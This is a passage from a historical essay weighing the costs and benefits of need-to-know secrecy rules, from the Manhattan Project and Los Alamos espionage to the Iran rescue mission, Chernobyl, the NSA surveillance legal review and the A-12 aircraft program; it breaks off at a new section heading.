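The real loss was probably smaller. S-50 could go up quickly because the nearly complete power station for K-25 could supply its steam. If Groves had ordered the plant in the middle of 1943, he would have had to wait for the station or build another source of steam. He also had less reason to want a supplementary process before the other two were in crisis. Since the separation came from a presidential decision about the Army and Navy, whether or not rivalry between the services was behind it, the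 case is weaker evidence about Groves's own rule than the Oak Ridge case.

### Szilard's eighteen months

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, made the best-known estimate of how long compartments delayed the bomb. He told a congressional committee after the war that the United States could have had it "eighteen months earlier". He said scientists had failed to realise that they might produce enough uranium-235 for bombs because the two facts they needed to put together were in different compartments.

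Szilard (1944) explains what he had in mind in a memorandum, *Proposed Conversation with Bush*. He recalls that in the autumn of 1940 administrators prohibited free discussion between groups working on related uranium problems. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying fission, while Harold Urey was working on ways to separate uranium-235. The two groups no longer had adequate contact. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant nuclear measurements, but they did not see that the separated uranium-235 could be used to make a lightweight bomb. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects, did see this, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

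If Szilard's account is right, compartments within a single university caused this error by keeping two facts apart, and the British experience is unusually good evidence that people with both facts would have caught it. The error happened under civilian management, about two years before Groves arrived, so it counts more against compartments in general than against anything Groves did.

The figure of eighteen months is harder to support. Even if the Columbia scientists would have seen the connection without the rule on the day it began in autumn 1940, the British warning came less than a year later. The delay may have grown because the late insight also held up money and factories. But Szilard also complains that the government underfunded the work until the end of 1941. An earlier insight might have brought the money sooner, or the scientists might have had the right idea and still been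 unable to act on it.

Szilard also writes in the memorandum that the project lost four months to an engineering contractor that the scientists considered incapable, and five when a committee moved an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee. He blames these delays mainly on administrators who gave authority to people without direct knowledge of the work. Compartments contributed because scientists who could not discuss a problem together could not put a joint recommendation on record, though managers can ignore good advice in a completely open organisation too.

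He also thought it "more likely than not" that better-informed scientists would have invented faster and cheaper ways to separate uranium, though he conceded that nobody could name those inventions. He suggested that proof might come if German physicists turned out to have a vastly superior method. They didn't, but the German effort was so much smaller that their failure is weak evidence of what the Americans missed.

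Szilard's memorandum has a more convincing example. Du Pont, the chemical company building plutonium reactors in Washington State, asked the Chicago scientists separate questions. If Du Pont asked for a safe distance between reactors, Szilard explained, the scientists would make the most pessimistic assumptions imaginable and reply ten miles. If they could have considered the whole project, they would have weighed safety against the labour, materials and time that such distances required. The first three reactors were ten miles apart, on a site that needed 180 miles of road. The example shows how a group can answer a question correctly and still give bad advice, though secrecy was only part of the problem, since Du Pont did show Chicago its blueprints.

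### Groves's office as the place where facts met

Others judged the system by how well the whole project fitted together. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, observes that histories of the project had made much of the scientists' performance, especially at Los Alamos. He writes that Groves understood that their contributions were crucial but only one of many critical components. If so, a physicist's frustration is a poor measure of how much the rules hindered the project, because the physicist could not see the factories, power stations and supply contracts that also had to be ready on time.

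The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project. On this view, his office combined the information that the rules kept separate elsewhere. For example, in one part of the museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, from 1965, he says that soon after his appointment he realised that a bomb would need design work as well as uranium and plutonium. He feared that the material would be ready before anyone knew how to use it, so he pressed for a laboratory to design the weapon.

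The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge are a better example, because each depended on the others. By 1945 some uranium passed through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the last stage of the electromagnetic plant, while other batches took different routes. New units kept starting up, and each could change which routes were best. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves says that a group under Nichols worked out the combinations and that he checked them himself. No one confined to a single plant could have done that calculation.

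When it came to foreign intelligence, Groves accepted much the same argument for pooling information that Szilard had made about scientists. Several American agencies were collecting reports on atomic research abroad, and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, feared that an agency that received only a fragment would not understand what it meant. At Marshall's request, Groves brought the work together under his own control.

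When a project relies on one busy person at the top for its overview, errors can get past him. Groves was not up to date on the Navy's work until Oppenheimer wrote to him, and his organisation misjudged the danger at Oak Ridge until Segrè went there. Both corrections came from scientists who had managed to learn something outside their own compartment.

In December 1942, Compton had proposed a middle course, which was to increase the number of "responsible persons who are free of compartmentalization", because too little exchange was delaying solutions to problems with the bomb. His wording implies that a few such people already existed, so the museum's description of Groves as the only one may be too strong. His proposal resembles a group of cross-compartment reviewers and would have left most of the staff under the ordinary rule.

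### What a fair estimate would need

The delays scientists complained about add up to more time than the bomb lost, because not every delay held it up. Groves told his interviewer that everything else had to be ready when the uranium arrived from Oak Ridge, so its delivery set the date for the Hiroshima weapon. Losing a month in enrichment could postpone that weapon by a month, but a group with time to spare might have lost a month without affecting the date. This is why the avoidable delay in using thermal diffusion to enrich uranium matters more than many delays that drew louder complaints, even if it was short.

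A historian would also have to establish, for each delay, which fact was missing, who lacked it and whether that person could have acted on it. The Columbia case comes closest to meeting this standard, because the British had the same two facts and drew the conclusion. For thermal diffusion, Bush and Conant had many of the facts and decided against the process, so the historian would have to estimate how much sooner a better-informed Groves would have changed course.

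Accidents that were avoided have to be considered separately, because they don't appear in the project's timetable. Segrè's visit, for example, may have prevented deaths and months of repairs. Errors that nobody discovered are not recorded at all, and Groves made them harder to find by giving most orders orally. He told his interviewer that anything on paper became a security hazard.

Compartments also protected secrets. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that investigators found about a hundred instances of espionage, none of which they could trace to Germany or Japan during the war. By April 1944, however, a Soviet agent in Chicago had obtained considerable technical information from laboratory employees. We can't tell whether the rules limited that loss without knowing what else those employees could have handed over in an open project. Soviet spies obtained their most useful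 material from Los Alamos, where Groves had allowed scientists to talk more freely.

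## Why Los Alamos was allowed open discussion and what that cost

Groves let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss almost all of the laboratory's work with each other. In return, they accepted unusually strict isolation from everyone else, including the rest of the Manhattan Project. Free discussion probably helped them redesign the plutonium bomb in under a year, but it also gave two Soviet spies a chance to learn about far more than their own tasks.

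### A fence in exchange for free talk

In 1942, groups at nine universities and institutes were measuring the nuclear properties that a bomb designer would need. *Manhattan District History*, the official record of Los Alamos (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), describes even this early work as seriously hampered because the groups were in different places. The next stage would require physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers to solve problems together, and many of those problems could not be foreseen. A need-to-know rule was poorly suited to this work, because an official can't decide in advance who will need a fact if nobody yet knows what the problem is.

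Many of the scientists Oppenheimer hoped to recruit had worked on other war projects and had come to hate compartmentalization. They and the Army could both accept free discussion inside the laboratory if it was more closed off from the outside than usual, so the planners chose an isolated mesa in New Mexico, about 40 miles by road from Santa Fe. The Army also wanted to keep secrets from spreading through the scientists' friends and professional contacts.

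Groves at first wanted the scientists to become Army officers. Oppenheimer was willing, but Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists he was trying to recruit, thought research would suffer in a military environment. According to *Oppenheimer and Groves*, a chapter in a history of the project, Oppenheimer then asked Groves and James Conant for a letter he could show to recruits. Groves and Conant promised in the letter (*Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, 1943) that the laboratory would stay civilian until at least January 1944, after which its scientists and engineers would be commissioned officers. The Army never carried out the plan to commission them.

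The letter also made Oppenheimer responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families. Hawkins and colleagues interpret his authority over security as a guarantee that the Army would not control what scientists told each other. It also made him accountable if they talked too freely.

Oppenheimer kept some restrictions on information within Los Alamos. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein describes Oppenheimer's memorandum of 21 June 1943 as a middle ground between Groves's compartments and the total exchange that most of the scientists preferred. Under the policy, people could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Group leaders could release specific information, and division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with a clearance. The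 library kept a list of who could see which secret documents. Oppenheimer left conversation unregulated, though he urged everyone to think before speaking.

This was a looser form of need-to-know. Under Groves's rule, workers got the facts they needed to do their jobs, but at Los Alamos they could also get facts that would help them do their jobs better. The people who granted access also worked on the science, so they were more likely than a security officer to see why a metallurgist might want a physicist's report.

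### Who could attend the colloquium

The laboratory's best-known forum was its weekly colloquium, which began in May 1943. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, suggested it. Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart* recounts that the Governing Board, a committee of division leaders and senior administrators, put Edward Teller in charge. Someone who went every week would have had a largely complete and accurate picture of the laboratory's problems and progress.

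Groves objected that the meetings were a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that they raised morale and could even improve security, because people who understood the work would see why it had to stay secret. Groves gave way on the condition that only "staff members" could attend. These were people with a scientific degree or equivalent training, whom the laboratory presumed could contribute to a general technical discussion or benefit from one. Technicians were excluded. Groves also forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, although the Department of Energy describes this information as vital to Los Alamos.

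Coloured badges helped enforce the divisions. Guards wore yellow ones, which let them into secure areas but did not entitle them to classified information, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Faces of Project Y*. Piccolo (2022), in *Guarding Science*, writes that secretaries to the scientific and administrative staff had the same top-level badge as their bosses, but the Department of Energy places clerical employees in a lower group. Most of the Army officers who ran the town knew little about the laboratory's work.

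Most technical information at Los Alamos travelled outside the colloquium, which has become a symbol of the laboratory's openness. Hawkins and colleagues name group and division meetings, seminars, informal conversations and regular reports as the main routes. They concede that the colloquium was the hardest to justify on narrowly technical grounds, and say its chief value was giving people a sense of common effort. Speakers tended to avoid militarily sensitive matters of little scientific interest, and sometimes left out the numbers. Groves could therefore probably have closed the colloquium without stopping most of the technical exchange, though it's impossible to count the useful conversations that began there.

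Hawkins, a philosopher, joined the laboratory as an administrator in May 1943 and sat on its Governing Board. He was therefore not a neutral observer, which makes his candour about the colloquium more persuasive and his praise of the laboratory's unity less so.

### Condon's resignation and the price of isolation

Oppenheimer's deputy, Edward Condon, resigned on 26 April 1943, before the colloquium began. According to Seidel, he believed that the security arrangements would prevent effective contact with the other parts of the project. On this account, he left partly because of the isolation the scientists had accepted in return for free discussion.

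Condon gave a longer list of reasons 25 years later, in an interview with Weiner (1968), *Edward Condon*. He remembered a water shortage, disordered machine shops, and delays from having to order supplies through an office in Los Angeles. He did not want to join the Army. There was no high school for his daughter, and he had understood that anyone who moved inside the fence would have to stay there until six months after the war. His employer, Westinghouse, also wanted him back to work on radar. He said he could no longer tell which of these reasons had been decisive.

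His memory wasn't always reliable. In the same interview he admitted that he had come to think of himself as the author of the laboratory's introductory report, when he had written up another physicist's lectures. By the autumn of 1943 he was working on uranium separation at Berkeley, another highly secret part of the Manhattan Project, so secrecy alone evidently did not keep him away from bomb work.

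Condon was right to worry about contact with other sites. During its first summer, the laboratory received vague, incomplete and contradictory estimates of when uranium and plutonium would arrive. The Governing Board complained that it could not make a schedule and that working without this information would certainly cause unnecessary delays. It asked for a full-time representative at Oak Ridge, but the November 1943 agreement only let Oppenheimer visit the plants there.

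The staff designing the weapon's mechanical parts also needed reports on guns, armour and detonators from agencies that were not supposed to know Los Alamos existed. They worked around this restriction with blind addresses, a Denver telephone number and identification cards from the National Defense Research Committee. These arrangements concealed who was asking, which must have made it harder for outside experts to volunteer useful information.

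Even so, security was imperfect. Night patrols found an average of about thirty secret documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up. Feynman discovered holes in the outer fence big enough to walk through. For fun, he kept leaving through the gate and returning through a hole, until the sergeant on duty noticed that he never came in through the gate.

### The plutonium crisis

In 1944 the scientists found that their planned plutonium bomb, which used a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another, would not work. The pieces could sustain an explosive chain reaction only when brought together. If a stray neutron started the reaction while they were still coming together, the energy released would drive them apart before most of the plutonium could react.

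The danger depends on how many stray neutrons appear during that short interval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one appears on average in every twenty firings. If they appear at random, the chance that a given firing has none is e^−0.05 (e is about 2.718), or about 95 per cent. If the plutonium gives off a hundred times as many neutrons, the average rises to five per firing and the chance of none falls to e^−5, or less than 1 per cent.

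Some of these neutrons come from spontaneous fission, in which nuclei split without anything hitting them. Segrè's group had made preliminary measurements of it at Berkeley in April and May 1943, before moving to Los Alamos. They put small samples in detectors and counted the large electrical pulses that fissions produced. Fissions were rare enough that other radiation could disturb the count, so at Los Alamos the group worked in a remote canyon.

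The first plutonium samples had come from particle accelerators, which could make only tiny amounts. In spring 1944 Segrè's group received plutonium from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge and found a much higher rate of spontaneous fission than in the earlier samples. Inside a reactor, some nuclei of plutonium-239, the form the designers wanted, absorb a neutron and become plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously far more often. The larger reactors in Washington State would expose plutonium to more neutrons, producing more plutonium-240 and raising the rate further.

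Chemists could remove other impurities that produced neutrons, but not plutonium-240, which is chemically the same as plutonium-239. Separating the two isotopes would have required another enormous plant, and no practical gun could bring the pieces of plutonium together fast enough. In July 1944 Oppenheimer and Groves gave up on the plutonium gun, though they kept the gun design for uranium.

The alternative was implosion, in which explosives placed around the plutonium squeeze it from all sides. This is much faster than firing one piece into another, but it works only if the explosives push inward almost perfectly evenly. In August the laboratory reorganised around the problem. It created an explosives division and a weapon physics division, which studied implosions by five methods, including X-rays and magnetic measurements. The laboratory successfully tested an implosion bomb about eleven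 months later, on 16 July 1945.

### How much did open discussion help?

Los Alamos probably did not need free discussion to discover that the plutonium gun would fail. Segrè's group was assigned to measure spontaneous fission and would have done so under Groves's rule too. Somebody then had to combine the result with the speed of the gun, but the Governing Board already did that kind of work, using the latest nuclear measurements to set requirements for the weapon designers and chemists. The board had only seven members at first and ten later, so a strictly compartmentalized laboratory with a similar board could also have found the problem.

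Openness probably mattered more in the redesign. Implosion needed explosives experts, theorists, metallurgists and people who could photograph or measure an event lasting a fraction of a second. A change in the explosive could alter the theorists' calculations, and a new measurement could force both groups to revise their work. Scientists who already knew the general problem could also change groups without weeks of access requests and briefings.

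But the laboratory had other advantages. A group under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been studying implosion since 1943, so the staff already had some theory and experiments to build on. The president had given the project the highest priority. Oppenheimer's leadership also mattered. Bethe recalled that nobody else at the laboratory came close to him in knowledge, and that he made people feel their work was important to the whole project.

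Some of the laboratory's expertise came from outside. Hawkins and colleagues write that its nuclear physicists had little experience with the movement of fluids, and that metal flows like a fluid under the pressure of an implosion. They credit Geoffrey Taylor, a British consultant, with much of the physical understanding that the mathematics had lacked. He showed, for example, that the boundary between two materials becomes unstable when the lighter one pushes the heavier one, a result that affected the design of the bomb. Free discussion made his advice easier to use, but he could give it only because the laboratory had admitted him.

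No second laboratory faced the same crisis under stricter rules, so nobody can say how many months openness saved. A rough comparison is the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, whose developers overcame serious technical problems while working in a more compartmented part of the project. Openness probably sped up the redesign, perhaps considerably, but the laboratory might still have succeeded without it, given the same people, money and earlier research.

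Feynman's punched-card computing group provides more direct evidence that information improved the work. The group worked nine times as fast after its members learned what they were calculating. If running two or three problems at once doubled or tripled their output, learning the purpose of the work and getting a new supervisor together still account for a further increase of three to four and a half times. The causes are hard to separate further because the recruits invented some of the better methods after they knew why the work mattered.

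One weakness of the bargain was that it mainly covered scientific staff, and these young recruits were technicians. The physicists depended on the recruits' calculations, but Oppenheimer had to get special permission to tell the recruits something that every physicist at the colloquium already knew.

### Would tighter rules have stopped the spies?

At least three people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union during the war. Security officers read the mail and listened to telephone calls but caught none of these spies (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). The three needed such different information for their work that tighter compartments would have affected each of them differently.

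Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and theoretical physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British scientific mission. He worked on the theory of implosion and gave his Soviet contacts details of the plutonium bomb's design, including its materials and dimensions.

Fuchs would have received much of this even under a strict need-to-know rule, because he needed it for his calculations. He was also producing some of the secrets himself. When Oppenheimer's group met in Berkeley in the summer of 1942 to review the theory of the bomb, it already had the results of British work by Fuchs and others. Hiding those results from him would have been pointless, and excluding him from later work would have deprived the laboratory of his contribution.

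When James Chadwick arrived in early 1944 to lead the British mission, its members did not yet know whether they would work separately on problems of his choosing or join American groups. They joined the American groups and eventually worked in nearly every division. A separate British team would have been more restrictive, giving Fuchs fewer chances to learn about the rest of the weapon. But if that team had taken on implosion, where British expertise was especially useful, Fuchs could still have passed on the most valuable part.

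Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18, was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. He worked on experiments related to implosion and gave the Soviets data on implosion and other aspects of the bomb's design. As a scientist he could attend the colloquium, where he could legitimately learn about other groups' work.

Tighter compartments would probably have limited what Hall could pass on more than what Fuchs could. A junior experimenter like Hall needs to know what to measure and how accurately, but he may not need to know how the whole weapon fits together. Hall would still have known the results of his own experiments.

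Stricter need-to-know rules might also have made the material Fuchs and Hall passed to the Soviets less useful. The Department of Energy describes Hall's material as an important supplement to Fuchs's and a confirmation of it. When reports from two people who don't know about each other match, an intelligence service can be more confident that neither is mistaken or feeding it false information. If Fuchs and Hall had each seen only their own part of the design, their reports would have overlapped less, and the Soviets would have had more to check for themselves.

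David Greenglass was an Army machinist in a workshop that made parts for implosion experiments. He passed on rough sketches of moulds for the shaped explosives, and later a crude description of the bomb. As a technician, he was already barred from the colloquium, and he lacked the scientists' broad access to documents.

The existing restrictions are probably part of the reason his information was so much poorer than Fuchs's or Hall's, though he also lacked their training. Stricter enforcement might have kept him from picking up a general idea of the bomb from the people around him, but he had to see drawings of the parts to make them. Managers could have divided the machining among more workshops, as they did with orders for raw materials elsewhere in the project, but this would have slowed repairs and led to more mistakes in fitting the parts together.

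Oppenheimer's argument that better-informed people would be more careful makes sense for a scientist who might gossip on a train, but it did not apply to Fuchs and Hall. Both understood how important the bomb was, and Wellerstein concludes that they acted mainly from ideology, although he suspects that ego also influenced Hall. Hall said decades later that he had been concerned about the balance of power. Knowing more about the weapon could only have strengthened that motive.

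Fuchs was also good at hiding his loyalties. In his 1950 confession he described using his Marxist philosophy to divide his mind into "two separate compartments", one that let him form ordinary friendships and one that protected his secret. His colleagues were astonished when they learned what he had done. He had been a Communist student in Germany, so a more sceptical background check might have worked better than stricter need-to-know rules. But it would also have kept out a very productive theorist when the laboratory was short of people who could do his job.

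The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American implosion design, in August 1949. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two. The estimate is uncertain because Soviet scientists still had to check the information, find uranium and build reactors, and they might have solved some of the design problems quickly by themselves. Open discussion at Los Alamos, which let Fuchs and Hall learn about other people's work, can account for only part of the time saved, because Fuchs had spied before he arrived there and much of his most useful material concerned his own work.

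The Soviet network used compartments too. Fuchs and Greenglass both gave material to the courier Harry Gold, and after his arrest Gold told the FBI everything he knew. Hall used a different courier, so Gold's testimony was useless against him. By the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what Hall had done, but it never had enough evidence for a strong case, and prosecutors never charged him.

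## Later secret programs in which errors went uncaught

Segrè reached Oak Ridge before the uranium there could hurt anyone. In several later secret programmes, errors were not caught in time, and official investigators then tried to establish who had known what. In the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, and at Soviet reactors including Chernobyl, specialists knew of a hazard that was unknown to the people facing it. In a US surveillance programme and a Navy aircraft project, secrecy may have kept out people who would have checked the work. Access rules played some part in most of these failures, but the investigators also found bad designs and overoptimistic managers.

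### Dust over the Iranian desert

On 24 April 1980 eight American helicopters left the aircraft carrier Nimitz to begin rescuing the hostages held at the US embassy in Tehran. They had to fly almost 600 nautical miles in the dark, at low altitude, to Desert One, a site where transport planes would meet them with fuel and troops. The plan required at least six working helicopters beyond that point, but only five were fit to continue, so the commander called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit one of the transport planes and eight men died.

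Six senior officers who had played no part in the mission later reviewed it under Admiral James Holloway, a retired head of the Navy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) concluded that unexpected helicopter failures and poor visibility had together ended the mission.

The poor visibility came from fine dust hanging in the air. A military weather team had known this could happen. By December 1979 the task force had access to an intelligence survey with information on suspended dust, and the weather section of the plan eventually included a table of how often it occurred in each place and month. The helicopter pilots said nobody had told them about the dust.

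Pilots can normally question a forecaster before a flight, but here the planners kept them apart to preserve secrecy. The weather team worked in the task force's intelligence section, and an intelligence officer carried its information to the pilots when he visited their training sites. The pilots received only what he brought, and the forecasters got no direct response from them. The reviewers thought that direct conversations between pilots and forecasters were the most likely way to discover which uncertainties mattered.

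The warning did not reach the crews, even though some people had both kinds of knowledge. The task force's planning staff included pilots who had long experience of the same types of aircraft and could speak to the weather team directly.

Even if the pilots had been told about the dust, the mission might still have failed. The forecast for that night did not predict poor visibility over long stretches of the route, so even a well-briefed pilot would have taken off expecting clear air. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers thought direct contact with the forecasters was unlikely to have changed the outcome. But pilots who understood the dust might have made a better decision when they flew into it. If they had all turned back, for example, they could have tried again on another night.

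Radio silence probably did more damage. Several instruments failed on one helicopter in the dust, and its pilot turned back when he was about 25 minutes from clear air and 55 minutes from Desert One. The crew of the leading transport plane knew about the dust cloud and the weather at Desert One but did not pass the information on. The pilot told the reviewers that he would probably have continued if he had known that the sky ahead was clear. His would have been the sixth helicopter. The radio silence was meant to stop Iranians from detecting the force, not to enforce need-to-know, but it kept the pilot from getting vital information he was entitled to have. The reviewers thought the task force could have told him with little risk.

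Secrecy had less to do with the loss of another helicopter, whose crew followed normal procedure in abandoning it after a warning of a possible crack in a rotor blade. The reviewers later found that this model had flown 38,216 hours without a crack of that kind, and that in 1974 the Air Force had allowed helicopters of the same family to fly up to five more hours at moderate speeds after such a warning. Nobody had gathered these facts for the crew. The reviewers suggested that an established squadron's staff might have done so, but the task force had put its helicopter unit together just for the mission.

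Secrecy also kept out people who might have criticised the plan. Early on, the planners considered appointing a few experienced outsiders to assess it as it developed, but decided against this to limit the number of people who knew. As a result, they checked their own work, and the Joint Chiefs judged it without their usual staff. As far as the reviewers could discover, nobody issued a complete written plan before the mission, so the Joint Chiefs had only oral briefings to go on. An outside critic would probably have asked for a written plan, and might then have questioned the small number of spare helicopters.

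The secret held, though a few people on the edges of the operation guessed its purpose and evidently kept quiet. The reviewers agreed that the mission depended totally on surprise, and they called the right amount of secrecy easily their most controversial issue. They recommended relaxing secrecy only slightly, mainly inside the task force.

### What the Chernobyl operators had been told

Soviet engineers had two warnings about the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. They did not tell the people who ran the plants what one of them meant, and they circulated the other in a form that led to no changes.

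The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and boiling water to carry away the heat. Operators slowed the reaction by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled such a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite. When the rod started down again, the graphite displaced this water, and the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up before the absorber arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to travel the whole distance.

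The danger depended on how many rods were already partly in the core, a margin that engineers expressed as an equivalent number of standard rods. With a margin of about 30, the emergency shutdown slowed the reaction strongly. With a margin of seven, it would have sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. Soviet researchers calculated these figures after the accident, and a Soviet commission cited them in its 1991 report. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) reprints that report alongside the conclusions of the agency's own safety advisers.

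The earlier warning was an accident on 30 November 1975 at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, which released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. The ministry responsible for the reactor's design set up its own group of experts, who understood by 1976 that the design was at fault and called for work on a faster shutdown system. According to the 1991 commission, nobody told the people in charge of operating RBMK plants the real causes.

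After the accident, according to Nuclear Engineering International, new rules required plants to get the chief engineer's permission to keep running with a margin below 26 rods, and to shut down immediately below 15. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought these limits were meant to keep power evenly distributed through the core. They did not know that the margin also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work, and nobody had given them the kind of explanation that Feynman insisted on at Oak Ridge.

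Experiments showed the rod effect in November and December 1983, during the first start-up of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. The start-up commissions proposed changes to the rods and limits on withdrawing them. The reactor's scientific managers warned that an emergency shutdown at half power might speed up the reaction, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

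In 1984 the chief design organisation told the other organisations involved and all RBMK plants, including Chernobyl, that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150. But nobody changed the operating procedures or explained to the staff why the restriction mattered. The IAEA advisers write that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many of those who knew seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The proposed limit was also inadequate, since the 1991 commission found that it would have permitted a margin of only three to five rods.

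On the night of the accident, the operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the pumps. The reactor's output had fallen unexpectedly, and they went ahead at about 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700. They had withdrawn nearly all the rods and probably did not know the margin, because the equipment that calculated it was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. Then an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons investigators could not establish, and the power surged. The IAEA's advisers think the rods probably had a decisive effect.

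The failure to act on the 1983 discovery is hard to attribute to a need-to-know rule. At least some of the information had reached the plants, and it had come partly from tests on the reactor that later exploded. Secrecy explains more about the years after 1975, when officials gave the plants an unconvincing account of the Leningrad accident. But the IAEA advisers describe a general lack of communication rather than an access list, and they found many other causes. The reactor's design violated Soviet safety standards, and until 1984 the body that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry that had designed the reactor. The operators also changed the test on the spot when they should have stopped.

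Outsiders' work with the data is better evidence for openness. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts mostly blamed the operators and did not mention the rod effect, but they supplied figures on rod positions and power distribution. When some analysts could not reproduce the surge in their models, they looked for a missing cause, and the rod effect came to public attention, apparently first through Western work. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. The analysts had an advantage over any earlier reviewer because they knew the reactor had exploded. Even so, within about a year, people outside the Soviet programme had worked out a flaw that its designers had not explained to the operators.

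### The surveillance program's only reader

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain communications without court warrants. The legal advice came from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch. Until early 2003, only one of the office's lawyers, John Yoo, had access to the programme, according to an inquiry report quoted in *Terrorist surveillance program unplugged*. His superior, Jay Bybee, never gained access.

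A 2008 law required a review of the programme, and the Inspectors General (2009) of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence carried it out. They reported that Yoo's successors had found serious faults in his work. His memorandum did not describe all the NSA's activities accurately. It also did not address a section of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section was arguably evidence that Congress had meant to limit what a president could do in wartime.

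Any competent lawyer who read the memorandum could have noticed the omission, because the statute was public. It was therefore not a cross-compartment error. The office normally had a second lawyer review an opinion, but the lawyer who wrote this one was the only person there with access to it.

The inaccurate description of the NSA's activities was harder to catch, because a reviewer had to know what the agency was doing as well as what the memorandum claimed. Two other Justice Department officials, Attorney General John Ashcroft and the intelligence lawyer James Baker, had access in the early years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps*. Access did little to help Ashcroft, who was busy and relied on the inaccurate memorandum. He approved the programme for two and a half years under what the inspectors general called a "misimpression" of the NSA's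 activities.

The faults emerged after new lawyers gained access to the programme. Yoo left in May 2003, and the White House gave access to Patrick Philbin, another Justice Department lawyer, who took over as Ashcroft's adviser on the programme. Jack Goldsmith became head of the Office of Legal Counsel that October, and Philbin persuaded David Addington, the vice president's counsel, to give Goldsmith access too. Philbin and Goldsmith's doubts led the Justice Department to reassess the programme's legality, and in 2004 it refused to approve an extension. Goldsmith then wrote a new opinion that defended much of the programme on different grounds.

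The same office therefore handled the same programme before and after the change. The new readers found errors in months that had gone unnoticed for two years. But unlike Yoo, they had not written the memorandum, and they may have held a narrower view of presidential power. If the White House had picked a second lawyer in 2001 because he agreed with Yoo, that lawyer might have found nothing.

The White House also controlled the access list. Officials may have kept it short to prevent leaks, or because more lawyers would have meant more objections. The inquiry could not settle which. According to Democracy Now!'s *Gov’t Report* (2009), the inspectors general and their staffs interviewed more than 200 people, but Ashcroft, Yoo, Addington and the former CIA director George Tenet refused to speak to them. The Justice Department's inspector general could not determine exactly what Yoo had discussed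 with the White House, or whether Ashcroft was fully aware of the advice Yoo was giving it.

Lawyers outside the government had even less chance to find the faults. The National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) explains that a private research group was still suing for the release of the legal opinions when the inquiry's report appeared in July 2009. The government could perhaps have removed the technical methods and published the legal reasoning without helping anyone evade surveillance.

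### The A-12's optimistic managers

The A-12, a stealth attack aircraft that the US Navy planned to fly from carriers, was a special access program. In January 1988 General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas agreed to develop it for a fixed price of about $4.8 billion. In April 1990 the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, assured Congress that it was broadly on course. Within weeks the companies told the Navy that the aircraft would be late and that they could not absorb the extra cost. Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, completed an official inquiry in November 1990, and Cheney canceled the program in January 1991.

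Beach found that the managers who made the wrong forecasts had the cost figures, which is evidence that access limits did not hide the overruns. The companies regularly reported what the finished work had cost and what it should have cost, and an analyst could use these reports to project the final bill.

An example with invented numbers shows how two people could read the same report differently. Suppose a project with a budget of $4 billion has spent $1.25 billion to complete work that was planned to cost $1 billion. If the remaining work also costs 25 per cent more than planned, the final cost will be $5 billion. A manager who assumes the remaining work will cost the planned $3 billion adds that to the $1.25 billion spent and forecasts $4.25 billion. The $750 million difference comes entirely from the assumption about the remaining work.

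Managers of the A-12 in the Navy and the companies kept choosing optimistic assumptions. Cost analysts with access to the programme forecast much larger overruns, but their superiors did not act on the forecasts, and Cheney had not heard them when he spoke to Congress. Beach blamed a culture in which managers felt they had to defend their programmes and avoid bad news, and he did not think it was peculiar to the Navy. Unclassified weapons programmes also regularly cost more than their managers predict, so the problem is not limited to secret work either.

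Secrecy probably made the optimism harder to correct. An unclassified programme of this size would have attracted more independent analysts, in Congress and elsewhere, and a manager who ignored one pessimistic forecast would soon have received another. On the A-12, a few officials could stop the bad news from spreading. But the evidence suggests that the overruns stayed hidden because of optimism, and that the access rules at most helped that optimism last.

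The companies later argued in court that the government had withheld knowledge about stealth from earlier secret aircraft, which other companies had built, and that this had contributed to the A-12's problems. If they were right, the engineers had struggled with problems that another secret program had already solved. The government replied that a trial of the claim would expose military secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that, for this reason, judges could not decide the claim, and the two sides settled in 2014. Because of this secrecy, no one outside the government has been able to find out whether the access rules contributed to the A-12's problems.

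### Corona and its dozen failures

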